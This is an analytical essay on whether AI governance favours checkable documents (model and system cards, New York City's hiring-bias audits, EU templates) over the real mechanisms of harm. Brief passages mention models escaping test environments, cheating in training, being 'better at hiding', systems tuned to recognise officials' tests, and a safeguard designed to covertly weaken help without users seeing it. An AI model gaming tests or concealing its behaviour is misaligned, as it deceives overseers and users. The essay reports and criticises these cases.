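# Do AI governance efforts drift toward measurable artifacts and away from the mechanisms of risk?

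## What the charge of drift means and how it can be tested

AI governance is the set of laws, company policies and international agreements through which governments and companies try to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing harm. Much of what it produces is written, including developers' published descriptions of their models, disclosure forms, corporate pledges, incident reports, summit declarations and legal thresholds based on how much computing power went into a system. One charge against the field is that officials and companies have, over time, put more of their effort into things like these, which someone can check quickly, and less into addressing the ways AI systems actually hurt people.

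A restaurant kitchen has the same problem on a small scale. The staff must keep the refrigerator cold, because bacteria multiply in warm chicken, and they must write its temperature on a sheet twice a day. A visiting inspector can read the sheet or put a thermometer in the chicken. Reading the sheet takes ten seconds, but an inspector who does nothing else will pass a kitchen where a cook invented the week's entries, even if the refrigerator is broken. An honest sheet is still useful, because a cook who writes down nine degrees Celsius has found a fault, but it makes the food safer only if someone acts on it.

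### From hazard to harm

Harm from an AI system usually results from a sequence of causes. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) describes a fatal crash in Arizona in 2018. A self-driving test car detected a woman crossing a dark road 5.6 seconds before it hit her, but its software could not determine whether she was a pedestrian, a cyclist or something else. The human driver, who was supposed to take over when the software failed, was allegedly watching television on a phone. A *mechanism of risk* is a sequence like this one, in which a hazard arises (a moving car with unreliable perception), safeguards fail (the driver), harm follows (the woman's death) and the response comes too late or is too weak (no adequate response came in the seconds available).

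The *coverage* of a law, pledge or form is the set of steps in that chain that it changes rather than just describes. For example, a rule that made the car stop whenever the driver looked away would change the safeguard. If a rule only made the company publish its policy on attentive drivers, the driver could still watch television, so the rule would describe the safeguard without changing it.

Description can still lead to change if it reaches someone with the power to act. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer who read the company's safety plan might have called for more testing at night. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes two purposes of disclosure rules. A rule meant to inform the public achieves its goal when the form is published. If the purpose is instead to make managers notice and reduce a danger, the form is only the first step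 of a management process, and one has to check whether the later steps happened.

(The chain is a simplification. The flood after Hurricane Katrina killed people because a levee broke and also because public services were weak, and a better levee would have dealt with only one of those causes.)

### Four ways to check one rule

Rules also differ in *administrability*, or how little work it takes an official to check compliance. A hypothetical rule might require every company with a public chatbot to have a plan for conversations in which a user talks about suicide. An official could check compliance with this rule in any of four ways.

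| Level of checking | What the official does | How a company with a bad chatbot could still pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The document exists | Finds the plan on the company's website | Copy another company's plan |
| Read a number | Reads that the chatbot offered a crisis line in 97% of test conversations | Choose easy test conversations |
| Judge the content | Decides whether the plan deals with slang, teenagers and very long conversations | Write a good plan and ignore it |
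| Test the system | Holds unannounced conversations with the chatbot | Tune the chatbot to recognise the official's tests |

An *artifact* is a document, number, certificate or declaration whose existence an official can check without examining the AI system or its safeguards. The plan and the 97% figure are both artifacts. Only the official who talks to the chatbot examines the system itself.

The invented rule scores poorly on the other scale, coverage, because it requires a plan but changes no step of the chain. With the words "and must follow it" added, it would cover the safeguard, provided the plan is adequate. With a further duty to alert trained staff during a dangerous conversation, it would also cover the response.

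A rule can be easy to check and still act directly on a safeguard. Coglianese and Crum mention a rule that would require a chatbot to give out crisis hotline information when someone asks it for self-harm instructions. An official could check compliance in a minute by typing a prompt. An easy check like this can address a danger that is narrow and has a well-known remedy. The charge of drift is most plausible for broad dangers with no well-known remedy.

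### Where the suspicion comes from

The idea that checking can displace the thing checked is older than AI governance. Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, described an "audit explosion" in a pamphlet of that name and then in a book, *The Audit Society*. According to LSE's summary of the research, auditing had grown from a neutral way of gathering and presenting evidence about an organisation into a form of governance and control. This gives an organisation reason to make itself auditable, which is different from being safe or good. In her 1997 article *‘Improving ratings’*, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern observed that teaching audits in British universities examined the institution's provision for educating students more than the education itself.

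In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, Power (2019) sets out a model of why auditing persists and expands, and concludes that it may add value as well as destroy it. In *Auditability in the digital age*, he warns that auditing of algorithmic systems may become just another app attached to the system under audit, so that the auditor's evidence no longer comes from an independent source. This bears on the bottom row of the table above, because an official who tests a model using the developer's own tools and logs has examined the system only in part.

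The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the 1970s, the British economist Charles Goodhart noticed that the statistical relationships on which central banks based their monetary targets had broken down. Some decline was to be expected after the oil shock and the property crash, but he was struck, as he recalled in *Goodhart's Law* (2018), that the breakdowns seemed worst in the quantities that the authorities had chosen as targets. He joked at a conference in Sydney in 1975 that a regularity in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Any *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing that matters, can fail in this way, including the 97%. But the law describes a tendency, and how fast a given proxy becomes unreliable has to be checked case by case.

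Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied how American employers responded after Congress outlawed workplace discrimination in very general terms. According to *Organizations and Law*, from the podcast Talking About Organizations, her 1992 and 1999 articles found that employers responded in many different ways, and that certain responses, such as the internal grievance procedure, spread because they succeeded as symbols of effort. Edelman (2016), in *Working Law*, describes how judges came to defer to these structures. An organisation practises *symbolic compliance* when it adopts structures that signal obedience without changing the conduct at issue. Judicial deference makes this worse, because the law then comes to mean whatever firms were already doing. *Laurie Edelman scholarship and mentorship in action* repeats her warning against inferring compliance "from the presence of ineffective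 symbolic structures". Some structures are effective, such as a grievance procedure that gets harassers dismissed, but the existence of a procedure doesn't show whether it works.

Power, Goodhart and Edelman give reasons to distrust artifacts, but Cary Coglianese's work explains why a sensible regulator might still ask for them. Coglianese and Lazer sort rules by the stage of a firm's activity at which they intervene. A rule can prescribe means (install this filter), prescribe results (emit no more than this much), or require a management plan, in which the firm identifies its own hazards and writes its own procedures. Prescribing results works best when the government can measure them cheaply, and prescribing means works best when firms are alike and their technology is stable. When neither condition holds, a plan may be the only option left.

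Coglianese and Crum place AI in that last category. Its uses are too varied and change too quickly for fixed designs, and its harmful outputs are often too numerous or ill-defined for an outsider to monitor, so a required plan "may be the only practical option". This complicates the charge of drift, because required plans would produce a lot of paperwork even if everyone involved were sincere. The argument is weaker for the handful of companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, because they are much more alike than a chatbot and a car's braking system. Their technology does change quickly, though, which counts as variety under Coglianese and Lazer's definition.

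Rules that require a plan differ in how deep the checking goes. Under the US Department of Agriculture's 1996 food-safety rules, a meat plant must find the points in its process where contamination can be controlled, set a limit for each, monitor it and keep records. Inspectors may read all of this, take samples and make their own measurements. Massachusetts requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to write a plan for using less and have a state-authorised planner certify it, but they do not have to carry out the plan, and the public cannot see it. Both are management-based rules, and an AI law that requires a safety plan could resemble either.

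Studies have found measurable benefits from plan-based rules in some industries, but leading experts on this approach are cautious about it. Coglianese and Crum warn that firms may "go through the motions" without continuing oversight. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash judged that such strategies were unlikely to produce large or reliable enough results to become the mainstay of environmental protection.

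### Three forms of drift

*Drift* is a shift over time from acting on the mechanism of risk toward producing artifacts. A form that has only ever described a model may deserve criticism for its low coverage, but it has not drifted. Drift can happen at three moments, and it leaves different evidence at each.

*Cutback at adoption* happens when a proposal that would have changed a safeguard becomes law as a duty to publish something. Researchers can test for it by comparing the bill as introduced with the bill as enacted, duty by duty. For example, a requirement for outside testing may have become a requirement to describe one's testing policy. A single cut is weak evidence of a trend, because opening drafts often contain demands that their sponsors expect to trade away. A series of cuts that all removed duties to act and kept duties to publish would be stronger evidence.

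*Weakening at revision* happens when a company or government rewrites an existing commitment so that it requires less. For example, a promise to halt under stated conditions might become a promise to consider halting. The evidence comes from comparing successive versions of the text. The comparison has to include whatever replaced the deleted words, because a developer may drop a crude threshold after finding a better test, which does not weaken the commitment.

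*Shift in compliance* is the hardest to show, because the text of the rule stays the same while effort moves toward whatever earns the score. Showing it requires both the score and an independent measure of the danger that nobody was rewarded for improving. If the score improves and the independent measure does not, that is good evidence of a shift. In the chatbot example, an official could reword the standard test conversations and check whether the 97% result holds. If both measures improve together, the charge of drift fails for that case, even if the rule generates a lot of paperwork.

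Anyone testing the charge should also look for movement the other way, from documents toward tests of systems, because a search limited to documents would miss it.

### A stronger claim about AI

In *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, Frimpong (2026) goes further than any of these and proposes that growing regulatory pressure can make an organisation look better governed while reducing its actual control over its AI systems. In this account, committees multiply until nobody clearly has the authority to stop a system, and ethics boards advise without a veto. Control passes to outside vendors and cloud providers, while the organisation stays responsible for what their systems do. Layers of approval also slow the response to an incident. This moves the focus from what an organisation knows about its risks, which is Power's concern, to who in it can act.

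Frimpong presents this as a hypothesis, without data. It mainly concerns organisations that use AI they did not build, such as banks and hospitals, so it applies only loosely to the companies that train the models. The paper lists observable signs, including unclear veto powers, duplicated oversight and slow escalation. Some of the signs would be poor tests. For example, a hospital may depend on a software vendor because building its own model costs too much, whatever the regulations require. The signs given for inversion itself, heavy formal governance together with a weak ability to intervene, are also nearly the same as its supposed causes. A better test would measure how long an organisation takes to switch off a faulty system before and after a new rule adds to its procedures.

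### Rival explanations

The main rival view is that documents come first because later rules need the evidence they contain. A government that does not know how often a safeguard fails cannot set a sensible limit on failures, so it begins by making companies write things down. California's law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, follows roughly this approach. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) proposes regulating the same models through broad duties first and specific ones later. That order is not guaranteed, and the paper notes that American nuclear regulation moved toward principles over time. If documents are there to build evidence, we should find officials reading them, companies reporting in ways that allow comparison, and later rules drawing on the documents' contents. Years of filings that no rule-maker uses would count against this view.

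Another explanation is that the science of measuring AI risk is young. An official cannot check a model against a standard that no one knows how to write, and putting a bad test into law may be worse than requiring a description, since companies will then work to pass the test. If many artifacts are empty because no one yet knows what to measure, requirements should become more demanding wherever measurement improves. If a reliable test appears and regulators still require only a policy document, ignorance no longer explains the requirement.

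The political explanation is that only modest rules can pass. Companies oppose duties that cost them money or delay a release, legislators need votes, and a disclosure law may be the most that a sponsor can get. On this account, proposals do get cut back, but the sponsor still wanted to reduce the danger and accepted what could pass. This is hard to separate from the argument that the science is young, because opponents of a strict duty will say that nobody knows how to carry it out. The record can sometimes distinguish the two explanations. If lawmakers removed a test that several companies were already running voluntarily, the state of the science was not what stopped them.

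## Model cards and system cards

A *model card* is a developer's published description of an AI model, its tests and its limits. Model cards are a good first test of the charge because their inventors wrote down what they wanted the documents to achieve before any law required them. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the format after a series of failures that buyers could not have foreseen. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she and other researchers then showed that such systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women. A police force that bought one of these systems based on a single accuracy figure would not have known about this disparity.

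The proposed card was one or two pages long. Its most important part was test results for separate groups of people, and for combinations such as age and race together. Mitchell and colleagues compared this to crash testing, where engineers did not use female dummies until research on real crashes showed that side impacts caused serious head injuries more often in women than in men. Another part of the card listed unsuitable uses, as a warning label on a toy does. The card was supposed to make people safer by informing the reader's choices. Someone choosing a model would see that it failed for the people it would be used on, and would pick another or fix it.

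Model cards had no effect by themselves, and they worked best for models with a narrow task. The two sample cards in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" describe one model that detects smiles in photographs and another that detects toxic comments.

### From two pages to three hundred

A chatbot that writes code and answers questions about viruses has no short list of intended uses. Developers of such models now publish a *system card*, which covers the model and the software and safeguards around it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated 9 June, is 319 pages long. System cards have also become routine, and by late 2026 OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page listed cards for a cybersecurity model, an image generator and an image classifier, along with addenda to older cards.

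Anthropic's card of November 2026 shows how much an outsider can check. It describes Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is open to everyone and has strong blocks on biology and cybersecurity, while organisations must apply to use Mythos. Mowshowitz reviewed the card section by section in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The card covers many topics, including biological threats, hacking, escapes from test environments and cheating during training, and includes testing by outside organisations.

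In one exercise, participants used Mythos 5.2 on a scientific problem about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. However, no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the second of its biology thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards.

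An outsider can confirm that the card exists and that the numbers have risen since the last one. Anyone can pay for Fable 5.2, rerun public tests on it and try to get around its biology safeguards with prompts. Repeating the bacteriophage exercise would be much harder, because it would take graders, a group of people with the right expertise, and Anthropic's permission to use Mythos.

A reader who accepts every number in the card still can't tell whether Anthropic made the right threshold decision. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold. He called such marginal assessments "a function of vibes", though he thought most of them turned out well.

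Mowshowitz also disagreed with Anthropic's judgment that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed another threshold, the one for AI that speeds up AI research. A few days earlier METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as three. Mowshowitz could dispute the judgment because he had this outside estimate to compare it with, but no such estimate exists for most claims in a card.

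### What the Transparency Index found

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a recurring study in which researchers from Stanford and other universities score developers of foundation models (large models that can serve many purposes) on how much they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

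The 2024 and 2025 averages are not directly comparable. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed the indicators for the first time and made several of them stricter. It also added four companies, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, whose scores ranged from 14 to 32. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49. In 2024, companies could earn points by disclosing new facts in a report to the index, which explains much of the rise in the average from 37 in 2023.

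Changes in individual companies' scores should be read with the same caution. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while Amazon, Anthropic and Google each lost six or fewer. IBM and the business software company Writer gained, and IBM's score of 95 was the highest in the history of the index. The stricter indicators therefore did not lower every score, but they may have lowered some companies' scores more than others. Scores also depend on the effort companies put into reporting. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, and only 30% of the companies contacted in 2025 agreed to submit one, down from 74% the year before. Mistral submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025.

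Cases where a company stopped disclosing a particular fact are better evidence of a real decline because they don't depend on the scoring. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the amount of computation, energy use and carbon emissions involved in training its model, but in 2025 it did not.

Companies were most secretive about their training data, the computing power used in training, and how people use the models after release and with what effects. Google, OpenAI and four others earned no points for basic facts about the model, such as its size and architecture. Long system cards have the same gaps. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the size, architecture, training data and training methods of Claude Mythos 5 as undisclosed, even though the model's system card is 319 pages long. In OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025),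 the section on training data opens with a general sentence about "diverse datasets", including public information from the internet. OpenAI's mid-2026 card for GPT-5.6 opens the same section in almost the same words.

This gap is not a case of drift, because Mitchell and colleagues had already conceded that details of training data "may not be possible to provide in practice" and asked only for minimal information in that case.

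Companies disclose much more about their tests, but not enough for anyone to repeat them. Wan and colleagues found that companies often gave little detail about their methods. They also found that none adequately disclosed how much the training data overlapped with the test questions, which matters because a model will do well on questions it has already seen.

The index measures how much companies disclose, not how safe their models are. IBM scored 95 for openness on subjects ranging from data sources to energy use, and its models are not among those that raise the most serious worries about weapons or hacking.

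### Full cards with thin safety sections

Most models never get a system card. Their developers upload them to Hugging Face, a public website for downloading models, with a card in a standard format. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, examined 100 of these cards. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, its evaluation metrics and the computing power it required. About 65% covered safety evaluation and about 60% covered bias, often superficially. Mitchell and colleagues had wanted buyers to be able to compare models side by side, but this is difficult because the 100 cards used 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information alone.

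Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, looked at the 500 most-downloaded models on the site in January 2026. Of these, 498 had a card and 376 had safety-specific fields, but only 106 had an acceptable use policy. The figure of 376 overstates how many cards give useful safety information, because many safety sections consist of a disclaimer that the model "may generate harmful content" and don't explain how anyone tested it or when its safeguards fail.

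Chae and colleagues measured how full model cards were by counting keywords, so a card could score well by mentioning many dangers even if the developer had tested for none. The best predictor of a fuller card was who had made the model. Cards from Meta and Google contained many safety-related terms, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few. Popularity explained less than 1% of the variation. If users were demanding better safety information, the most popular models should have fuller cards, but they don't. Users may still care about cards in some way, since *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 cards, found that cards had a moderate effect on downloads.

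A likely reason for the pattern is that some sections take less effort than others. A developer already knows a model's architecture and benchmark scores from building it, so those sections take minutes to write. A safety evaluation requires new work, and the developer can fill that section with a one-line disclaimer instead.

Scores for completeness can also mislead. Mamirov and colleagues used the majority vote of three language models to determine whether the documentation of 50 models covered 23 topics. Safety evaluations and critical risks made up 45% of the total. xAI was among the leaders, at about 80%, but in the Transparency Index of the same month it scored 14 out of 100 and tied for last. The two assessments covered different subjects and gathered evidence differently, so both results may be right, but a company or regulator could quote either score.

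Some intended readers of these documents anticipated their problems. Between July and October 2023, before system cards had grown to their present length, Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova (2024), in *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?*, interviewed 19 people who worked on AI policy in law, government or civil society. Each reviewed a completed model card or similar document. They thought such documents were valuable but worried that companies would document their most admirable models rather than their riskiest ones. They also thought that people relied too much on transparency to bring about change, and that the documents could shift the duty of safe use onto ordinary users. A disclaimer that isn't backed by a test is a fair example of that shift. The sample was small and mostly American, and the study recorded opinions, not effects.

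### The late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In late March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet, without a model card. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that critics considered this a breach of Google's public promises, including its 2023 promise at the White House to publish reports on major new models.

Google published the six-page card 22 days after releasing the model. Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, described the documentation as "meager". Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate" and promised a fuller technical report later. On 28 April it added a 17-page document detailing specific evaluations. These showed significant improvements in areas including hacking, though Google did not yet consider the improvements dangerous. The document mentioned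 outside testers without naming them. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing the company of violating its commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*).

The criticism may have helped produce a longer document, but Google had already said more was coming. If Google's evaluation was right, the delay probably hurt nobody, but it shows that the release did not depend on the card. People used the model for more than a month before anyone outside Google could read the detailed results, and they would have done so even if those results had been alarming.

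xAI went further and released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no system card, mentioning internal evaluations but giving no details (Nolan, 2025). A card can also leave out the version that people use. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of its models, which use more computing power for each answer. The extra computing power can raise a model's scores on dangerous tasks, so OpenAI ran its biological tests on GPT-5 Pro as well. The GPT-5 card still describes Pro as the same model on a different setting, which would make a separate card unnecessary. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, the card covered only the standard reasoning version.

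Google had a similar problem in early 2026. According to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, from the newsletter Model Republic, Google released an updated version of Deep Think and cited the evaluation of the previous version, adding that further tests had found the update safe. A week later, it published a card for a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the updated Deep Think was apparently already using.

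### What outsiders have done with cards

Cards do give outsiders useful information, including results that embarrass the company. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported that the model's hacking ability met OpenAI's own "Critical" threshold, and described the model in the headline as "better at hiding". Both facts came from OpenAI. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a fuller account of its limits, including a statement that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

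The strongest example is Anthropic's card of June 2026. In it, Anthropic described a safeguard that made the model less effective when someone asked for help with developing advanced AI models, and stated that the safeguard "will not be visible to the user". A Hacker News reader quoted the passage in a discussion titled *System Card* within an hour of the link going up. Two days after publication, Anthropic revised the card, and its list of changes shows that the safeguard itself had also changed and now passed such requests to an Opus model instead. The timing does not prove that readers caused the change, but without the card, users would have had great difficulty discovering a safeguard designed to be invisible.

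A published statement can also become evidence against the company that made it. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating its published safety commitments, and therefore Californian law, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. According to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill, California now also requires large frontier developers to publish a transparency report for each model they release, so a missing card is a legal matter as well as a broken promise.

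This gives some support to the view that publishing documents helps bring about rules. So does the Transparency Index, since Wan and colleagues report that its first edition informed the European Union's transparency requirements for general-purpose models. But in both places the early documents led to requirements to publish more documents. The evidence would be stronger if a legislator had taken a failure rate from a card and set a limit on it, which didn't happen in either example.

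### Coverage and administrability

A rule that requires a card could be among the easiest in AI governance to enforce or among the hardest, depending on how much the official checks. Checking only that a card exists is very easy, and almost every popular model on Hugging Face would pass. Reading the numbers takes longer, and judging the contents of a 300-page card takes an expert who knows the previous card well. Testing the claims about dangerous abilities is often impossible without the developer's cooperation.

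On coverage, a card does not by itself change any step between hazard and harm. It can help before release if the need to report tests leads a developer to run tests it would otherwise have skipped and to act on the results. This effect is weak when the developer can publish the card a month late. A card can also help after release if a reader finds a fault and the developer fixes it, as may have happened with Anthropic's hidden safeguard.

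The evidence for drift is mixed. Leading companies' cards have shifted from error rates on narrow tasks to dangerous abilities and attempts to defeat safeguards, sometimes with tests by outsiders. These topics are closer to the mechanisms of risk. Meanwhile, some companies have disclosed less about how they build their models. The thin safety sections of model cards on Hugging Face look like symbolic compliance, but they are evidence of drift only if earlier ones were better, and none of these studies shows that.

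## Disclosure forms: New York City's hiring audits and the European Union's templates

Developers choose what to put in their model cards. A government can remove that choice by prescribing a form, with set fields or a set formula, so that it can compare the information across companies. New York City did this for hiring software in 2021, and the European Union did it for general-purpose AI models in 2025.

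### What New York's audit measures

Employers use software to sort CVs, match applicants to jobs and score recorded interviews. New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers and employment agencies from screening candidates for a job or promotion in the city with an "automated employment decision tool" unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. Although most of them lease the software from a vendor, they are responsible for getting an independent auditor to do the work, posting a summary of the results on their website and telling candidates that software will assess them. The law took effect in July 2023, with penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

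The city rules (hosted online by American Legal Publishing) bar anyone who helped build the tool or has a financial interest in the employer or vendor from serving as the auditor, though one of those companies still pays the auditor. The auditor's main task is to calculate an *impact ratio*, one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. A HireVue (2023) report on the company's interview software, which Pfizer posted on its website, lists the three comparisons the law requires: by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined.

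Suppose a tool screens 200 men and 200 women, and passes 100 of the men and 84 of the women. The selection rates are 50% and 42%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.42 ÷ 0.50, or 0.84. American employers usually compare such figures with the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination that someone should investigate. This tool therefore looks acceptable. But the same 400 people could divide by age like this:

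| Group | Applicants | Passed | Selection rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men under 40 | 120 | 60 | 50% |
| Men 40 and over | 80 | 40 | 50% |
| Women under 40 | 120 | 80 | 67% |
| Women 40 and over | 80 | 4 | 5% |

A woman of 45 has a tenth of the chance of a man her age, and the ratio is still 0.84. The auditor does not have to examine age or disability. Yet *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that the first case of algorithmic hiring bias settled by the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), in 2023, concerned a system that automatically rejected all older applicants.

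The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool selected qualified people. A tool that passed weak female candidates and rejected strong ones would have the same ratio as a tool that did the reverse. When a tool gives scores instead of a yes or no, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. If half the women and half the men are above it, the ratio is a perfect 1.0, even if the employer interviews only the top tenth and no woman is in it.

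Auditors have some freedom over the data as well. Several employers that use the same tool may pool their records, and the average can hide one employer's bad results. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that an audit may leave out some historical data, such as particular periods, as long as the summary discloses the choice. The rules on American Legal Publishing's site also let an auditor omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This is statistically reasonable, because a ratio based on six people means very little. But Wright and colleagues found that published reports omitted 20% of their ratios on these grounds, and most of the omitted ratios were for indigenous groups.

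The calculation is routine enough to streamline with software. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe a tool their auditing company built to do this. They still found problems with the data, the metrics and the groups covered.

An impact ratio is a better artifact than a policy document because producing one requires looking at what the tool did to real applicants. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, confirms that employers need not take any specific action on the results. An employer could post a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaching Local Law 144, though it might well be breaching general anti-discrimination law. The audit makes hiring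 fairer only if applicants avoid employers with bad ratios, employers drop bad tools out of embarrassment or fear of a lawsuit, or another agency acts on the figures.

### Why an empty website proves nothing

In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students at Cornell University search for the required documents as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The 267 employers with open jobs in the city accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices. The sample consisted largely of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the results apply more to professional jobs than to jobs in warehouses or shops.

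The study does not show that 95% of employers were breaking the law. The law applies to a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one of them would need an audit, depending on how each describes its own hiring process. An employer with nothing on its website may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool is out of scope, may be waiting for an auditor, or may have chosen not to post a completed audit. Wright and colleagues list seven explanations, some lawful and some not, and call the inability to tell which one applies "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

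This is partly a result of how the city wrote its rules. The Council's text covered software used to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and the department then defined those words narrowly in rules that went through two rounds of public comment. The narrow definition reduced the number of tools covered, but it did not turn a duty to act into a duty to publish, because Local Law 144 was a disclosure law from the start.

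Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, if not most, fail that rule. Some auditors also had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the audit. One employer had posted a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups and removed it before the students began their search. This pattern is what one would expect if employers were hiding bad results, though Wright and colleagues could not prove that they were.

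Employers also have a motive not to publish their results. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum penalty for ignoring the law at $547,500 a year, while an unfavourable ratio could become evidence in a discrimination case that costs far more. A lawyer might reasonably advise a client with a biased tool to post nothing. The requirement is therefore weakest for biased tools, and a regulator who averaged the published ratios would greatly underestimate bias in the market.

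The law did change the conduct of at least one employer, which told the researchers that it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. Whether that employer's applicants were better off is unclear, because no law requires an audit of the people who read their CVs instead.

### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review judged enforcement "ineffective". The auditors called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints about hiring software, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that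 one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer allegedly breaking the law.

The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the public posting. An official who only checks that a report exists will miss most of these. The department had a written workbook for deeper reviews and could consult the city's technology office, but DLA Piper reports that it didn't use the workbook or consult the office when deciding about potential violations.

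All 32 companies came from published lists of employers that had posted audits, so the department checked employers that had made some effort to comply and ignored those that had posted nothing.

Before the Comptroller's report, DCWP had told the City Council that it had not received a significant number of complaints and would take an "education-first approach". A low number of complaints is poor evidence of compliance, because applicants often cannot tell that software rejected them, let alone whether the employer gave its score more weight than any other factor, and three-quarters of test complaints were misdirected. Accounts of the department's powers differ. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law did not let it investigate proactively, whereas Timko and Schmidt report the Comptroller's finding that the department could enforce the law proactively but rarely did.

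The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Among other things, it agreed to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools, which would bring it closer to examining the systems themselves. It declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or to investigate fully the potential violations that the Comptroller had found. (Timko and Schmidt work for a firm that sells bias audits, so they have an interest in stricter enforcement, but their account agrees with those of two law firms.)

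The department has since become more aggressive overall. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, along with a larger budget, more staff and a new research division. Levine's early priorities include algorithmic decision-making, and the law firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees. In May, Hoodline (2026) reported on a bill to create an AI oversight office inside the department, where people could complain if an algorithm had wrongly denied them a job, housing or credit. A good first test of the new approach would be whether the department returns to the violations it declined to pursue.

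Other states have looked at New York's law and taken different approaches. Nelson Mullins' *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) explains that Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from New York's but requires only notices, not a bias audit. Earlier versions of the bill would also have required employers to give the core reasons for an adverse decision, but legislators dropped that requirement. In Illinois, using AI in employment decisions has been a civil rights violation since January 2026 if the effect is discriminatory. Illinois employers must also give notice, but the state prohibits the harm itself and leaves them to work out how to avoid it.

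Connecticut's approach has one advantage over New York's. Connecticut courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they decide a discrimination claim, which gives employers a legal reason to test their software and fix what they find. In New York, a test mostly creates a document that a claimant's lawyer can use.

### The European Union's two forms

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of general-purpose models to document them for officials and for the companies that build products on them. It also requires developers to publish a summary of the material used in training. Developers can meet the documentation requirement by completing the Model Documentation Form, which is part of a voluntary code of practice from July 2025. For the public summary, they must use a template that the European Commission published the same month.

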